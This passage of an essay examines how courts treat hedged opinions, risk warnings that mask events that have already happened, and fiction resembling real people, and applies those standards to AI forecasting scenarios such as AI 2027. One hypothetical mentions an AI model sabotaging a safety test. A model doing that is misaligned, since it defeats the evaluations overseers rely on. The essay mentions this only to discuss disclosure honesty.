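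The funds argued that "we believe we are following the law" means the same as "we are following the law", so Omnicare was responsible if it had broken the law. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the Court, rejected this, using the example of a chief executive describing her company's televisions.

| What the executive writes | What would make it an untrue statement of fact |
|---|---|
| Our TVs have the highest resolution on the market. | A competitor sells a sharper one, even if she hasn't heard of it. |
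| I believe our TVs have the highest resolution on the market. | She doesn't believe it, and it is false. |
| I believe our TVs have the highest resolution because we use a patented technology that our competitors lack. | As above, or the company doesn't use such a technology. |

The pension funds accepted that Omnicare had been sincere, so they could not win on this point. Omnicare also argued that a sincere opinion conveys only what the speaker thinks and so can never mislead anyone, but the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. When a company writes "We believe our conduct is lawful", investors expect it to have made some meaningful legal inquiry. They would have reason to complain if it had never consulted a lawyer or if its lawyers had said the conduct was illegal. According to Courthouse News, Justice Kagan wrote that "magic words" such as "we think" can preface nearly any conclusion, and the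 resulting statement can still mislead investors.

The Court didn't require companies to disclose every doubt. Proskauer's *Supreme Court Clarifies Liability for Statements of Opinion in Registration Statements* explains that investors know opinions can rest on conflicting evidence, and that they should consider any hedges and disclaimers in the surrounding text. Investors who sue must also identify the specific facts the company left out. Kagan called this "no small task", according to Haynes Boone's *Omnicare Supreme Court Sets Liability Tests for Issuers Statements of Opinion*. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anyone. The funds' one promising allegation was that a company lawyer had warned that a particular contract carried "a heightened risk" of legal trouble.

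Omnicare's stated opinion was about the present, but the court's reasoning applies well to forecasts. When people who present themselves as professional forecasters write "we think", they suggest that they have studied the question and that their opinion fits what they found.

### Risks that had already happened

A hedge can also mislead by making a known problem sound like a possibility. In 2015 Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consulting firm, had obtained Facebook users' data through a personality quiz. About 250,000 people took the quiz, but it also collected data on their friends, for a total of more than thirty million people. In its February 2017 annual report, Facebook warned that improper access to user data "could" harm its business, but did not mention that such access had occurred. The scandal broke in March 2018, and Facebook's shares fell nearly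 18 percent in a week.

Shareholders sued, and in *In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*, Judge M. Margaret McKeown (2023) wrote for the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that they had made a sufficient case that the warning was misleading. The court had ruled similarly about Alphabet, Google's parent company, which kept warning that privacy concerns "could" hurt it after discovering a bug that had threatened users' data for three years. Both warnings were literally true, since something that has happened once could happen again. But people who hear "could" usually assume the speaker doesn't know that it has already happened.

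The safe harbour didn't help Facebook either. Facebook had warned that it couldn't provide "absolute security", but McKeown considered this warning too broad when the company already knew of a specific problem. She contrasted this with a case in which Twitter had said that improvements to an advertising product would take several quarters and that it was "not there yet". Those statements were cautious enough to protect Twitter, even though it hadn't disclosed the effects of a software bug.

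Facebook could also point out that newspapers had reported on Cambridge Analytica before the annual report came out. The court replied that information from elsewhere corrects a misleading impression only if it reaches the public with enough "intensity and credibility". Facebook had told reporters only that it was investigating, and in March 2017 a spokesperson said the company had found no wrongdoing.

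One of the three judges, Patrick Bumatay, disagreed. He thought the shareholders had not shown that the risk warnings were fraudulent, according to Justia's *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc* (2023). The Washington Legal Foundation, a free-market advocacy group, argues in *Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank* (2024) that the decision would make companies report so many trivial past incidents that investors couldn't find the important ones. That worry is reasonable for small incidents, but less so for one that affected thirty million people.

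The U.S. Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal to decide whether companies must disclose that a risk has materialised even if they know of no continuing threat to their business (A&O Shearman, *United States Supreme Court Dismisses As Improvidently Granted A Putative Securities Class*). Two weeks after hearing arguments, the justices dismissed the case in a single sentence (*Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank*, 2024). They left the Ninth Circuit's decision in place without ruling on whether it was right (Mann, *Justices dismiss Facebook-Cambridge Analytica data breach dispute*).

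The case then returned to the trial court, the Northern District of California. In February 2026, Judge Edward Davila let the shareholders proceed with their claim that Facebook had described the original misuse of data as hypothetical, but he dismissed several of their other claims (*In re Facebook, Inc. Securities Litigation*). Facebook had argued that it made no sense to try to deceive the public through warnings buried in a long document drafted by lawyers. Davila answered that the purpose of such documents is to inform the market. He was deciding only whether the case could continue, so he assumed that the shareholders' factual allegations were true and did not find that Facebook had committed fraud.

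A scenario author with inside knowledge could mislead readers in the same way. Suppose a former employee of an AI company writes a story in which one of the company's models sabotages a safety test in 2028, and she calls the story "one plausible path". If she saw a model do this last year, her disclaimer makes readers less worried than they should be.

### Real people in fiction

A novelist can harm a real person's reputation even if the book is labelled as fiction. In the early 1970s Gwen Davis Mitchell joined a group therapy session run by Paul Bindrim, a California psychologist whose patients undressed to help them open up. She signed an agreement not to write about it, then published *Touching*, a novel in which a psychiatrist called Simon Herford runs similar sessions and treats his patients crudely. Bindrim sued for libel, which is publishing a false statement that damages someone's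 reputation. He used recordings of the session to show how the novel differed from it.

The defendants argued that nobody could take a character in a novel for a factual portrait. Herford also differed from Bindrim in name, profession and appearance. A jury nevertheless found for Bindrim, and a California appeals court largely upheld the result in *Bindrim v. Mitchell* (1979). The court asked whether a reasonable reader would understand Herford to be Bindrim, acting as the book described. Witnesses who knew about Bindrim's sessions had recognised him in the character. A dissenting judge feared that the decision would threaten any novel that criticised a method of therapy.

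A notice that all the characters are invented, like the word "novel" on a cover, is some evidence of how readers will take the book, but it may not outweigh a character's close resemblance to a real person. Sidney's lawyers could safely argue about "John of the Stile" because nobody knew a man who matched him. An invented company in an AI scenario often has only a few possible real counterparts, so readers can easily guess which one it stands for.

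### The four sentences from AI 2027

By these standards, the benchmark forecast was wrong but not misleading. "We forecast" marks it as an opinion, and nothing suggests that the authors didn't believe it or had no basis for it. A company making the same forecast could have protected it further by naming something that might hold scores down. The disclaimer "one of many possible futures" names nothing of this kind. The authors come much closer in the box on "neuralese", where they identify one assumption and explain how the story would change if it failed.

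The impact claim is also an opinion, introduced by "We predict". A reader could reasonably expect the authors to have studied the subject, as they had, but not to have proved their conclusion. It is clear enough from the sentence that the claim assumes superhuman AI will arrive within the decade.

The best-guess sentence is harder to defend. A reasonable reader would expect a "best guess" to reflect what the authors thought at publication. But Lifland has said that the group kept OpenBrain's large lead partly to avoid rewriting the story, after it had begun to suspect a closer race. Like the omitted facts in Omnicare, this concerns how the authors formed the opinion they gave. They could reply that one outdated feature doesn't make the whole guess insincere, and that judges would read the sentence with its footnote about their "mode". The footnote doesn't mention the lead, so that reply works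 better for the date. A sentence saying that some details reflected the group's views from a year earlier would have solved the problem.

The theft is the least like a statement of fact. *AI 2027* dates it almost two years after publication, so nobody could reasonably read it as a report that spies had already robbed a real company. The legal answer would be different if the authors had known of such a theft in April 2025 and presented it as a future possibility. A scenario's claims about the past need more care. If a story set in 2027 mentioned in passing that the head of a thinly disguised company had hidden a safety failure in 2024, the future setting would be no defence.

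### Why scenario authors face few legal risks

*AI 2027* wasn't part of a share offering, so investors couldn't sue over it as the pension funds sued Omnicare. The safe harbour wouldn't apply either, since it covers only certain companies and people connected with them. Citrini Research is closer to these cases because it writes for investors, but its memo wasn't a company's forecast about its own business.

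American law also strongly protects speech about public affairs. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), a public official who sues for libel over official conduct has had to prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true. Courts are reluctant to hold publishers responsible for readers' decisions, too. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people used an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which wild ones were safe to eat, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the publisher and lost. The court said publishers have no duty to check the accuracy of their books, and worried that broader liability would discourage people from sharing ideas.

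That worry is a reason not to punish publishers, but it doesn't make the book more trustworthy. The law can also excuse people whom others would reasonably blame. In the Facebook case, the trial court dismissed the claim about the spokesperson who said that the company had found no wrongdoing. McKeown upheld the dismissal because the shareholders had alleged only that the spokesperson should have known better, which is not enough for fraud. A reader could still blame a forecaster for publishing a striking claim without checking it, and give her next forecast less weight.
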